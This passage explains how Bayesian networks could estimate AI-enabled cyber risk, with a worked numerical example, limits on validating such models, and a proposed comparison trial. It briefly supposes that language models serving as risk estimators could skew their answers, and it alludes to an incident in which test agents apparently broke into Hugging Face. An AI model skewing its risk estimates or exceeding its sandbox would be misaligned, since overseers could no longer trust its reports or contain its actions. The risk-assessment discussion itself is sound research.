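Some of the researchers who wrote up the workshop had earlier proposed using Bayesian networks to decide whether an AI-enabled cyber threat has crossed a limit. These are diagrams with arrows from causes to effects and a probability for each effect under every combination of its causes. SaferAI's method follows particular attacks step by step, while a Bayesian network represents the whole situation, including the defenders.

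A small invented network shows how this works. Experts think there is a 30% chance that a new model is capable of serious hacking and, independently, a 40% chance that companies' defences are weak. They estimate the yearly chance of a major attack in each case:

| | Weak defences | Strong defences |
|---|---|---|
| Capable model | 20% | 5% |
| Model not capable | 4% | 1% |

Averaging over the four cases gives a 4.8% chance of an attack, just below a limit of 5%. The model then passes a hacking test that 90% of capable models and 20% of other models would pass. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is capable rises:

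(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 66%

The chance of a major attack rises to 8.0%, which exceeds the limit and could trigger a pause or an audit. If companies then improved their defences, cutting the chance that they are weak from 40% to 10%, the chance of an attack would fall to 4.7% and the release could go ahead.

A Bayesian network handles new evidence well, but it can require many probabilities. An effect with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024, one for each combination of causes, and experts would have to guess most of them. A standard network also can't represent a feedback loop, such as attackers changing their methods in response to better defences.

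### What remains unvalidated

No AI catastrophe has happened, so nobody can check a model of one against past events, as an insurer can check a flood model against past floods. The workshop didn't settle what standard such a model should meet before people rely on it. Jackson and colleagues describe two partial checks.

Analysts can vary each number and see how much the answer changes. In the small network, after the model has passed its test, doubling the 1% figure raises the chance of an attack only from 8.0% to 8.2%. Doubling the 20% figure raises it to 13.3%, so that figure deserves more research. Analysts can use this check to see where an error would matter, but they can't use it to tell whether a figure is wrong.

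Researchers can also test single steps in a risk model. Suppose analysts assume that an AI system raises novice hackers' success rate from 10% to 20%. An experiment could give the system to one group of novices and withhold it from another. If the success rates were 12% with the system and 10% without it, the analysts would correct that step, though they still wouldn't know how many novices would attempt a real attack.

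Several participants asked whether language models could substitute for scarce human experts. Early results look promising, but nobody has shown that the models' estimates of AI risk are accurate. The models might also share blind spots with the systems they are assessing, or have incentives to skew their answers as they become more capable.

The results of any method will go out of date. The workshop participants generally thought that developers should update them when new evidence appears, as well as on a schedule. That evidence could be a much more capable model, a new kind of attack or a failed assumption. This favours scenarios with a written list of assumptions, because staff can see which step has changed, whereas a panel of experts that last answered in November 2025 would have to meet again.

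Jackson and colleagues, who include people behind both proposals, compare SaferAI's method with Bayesian networks on paper. They don't report a trial in which teams applied different methods to the same risk. Such a trial could give several teams who hadn't followed the news a description of OpenAI's test set-up as it stood before the Hugging Face break-in. Some teams would score a list of risks, and others would assume a break-in and work backward to its causes. Judges who didn't know which method each team had used could then count how many of the real causes each team found and assess whether its safeguards would have stopped the agents. The trial could show which method is better at finding causes, but a single incident couldn't show whether anyone's probabilities were right.
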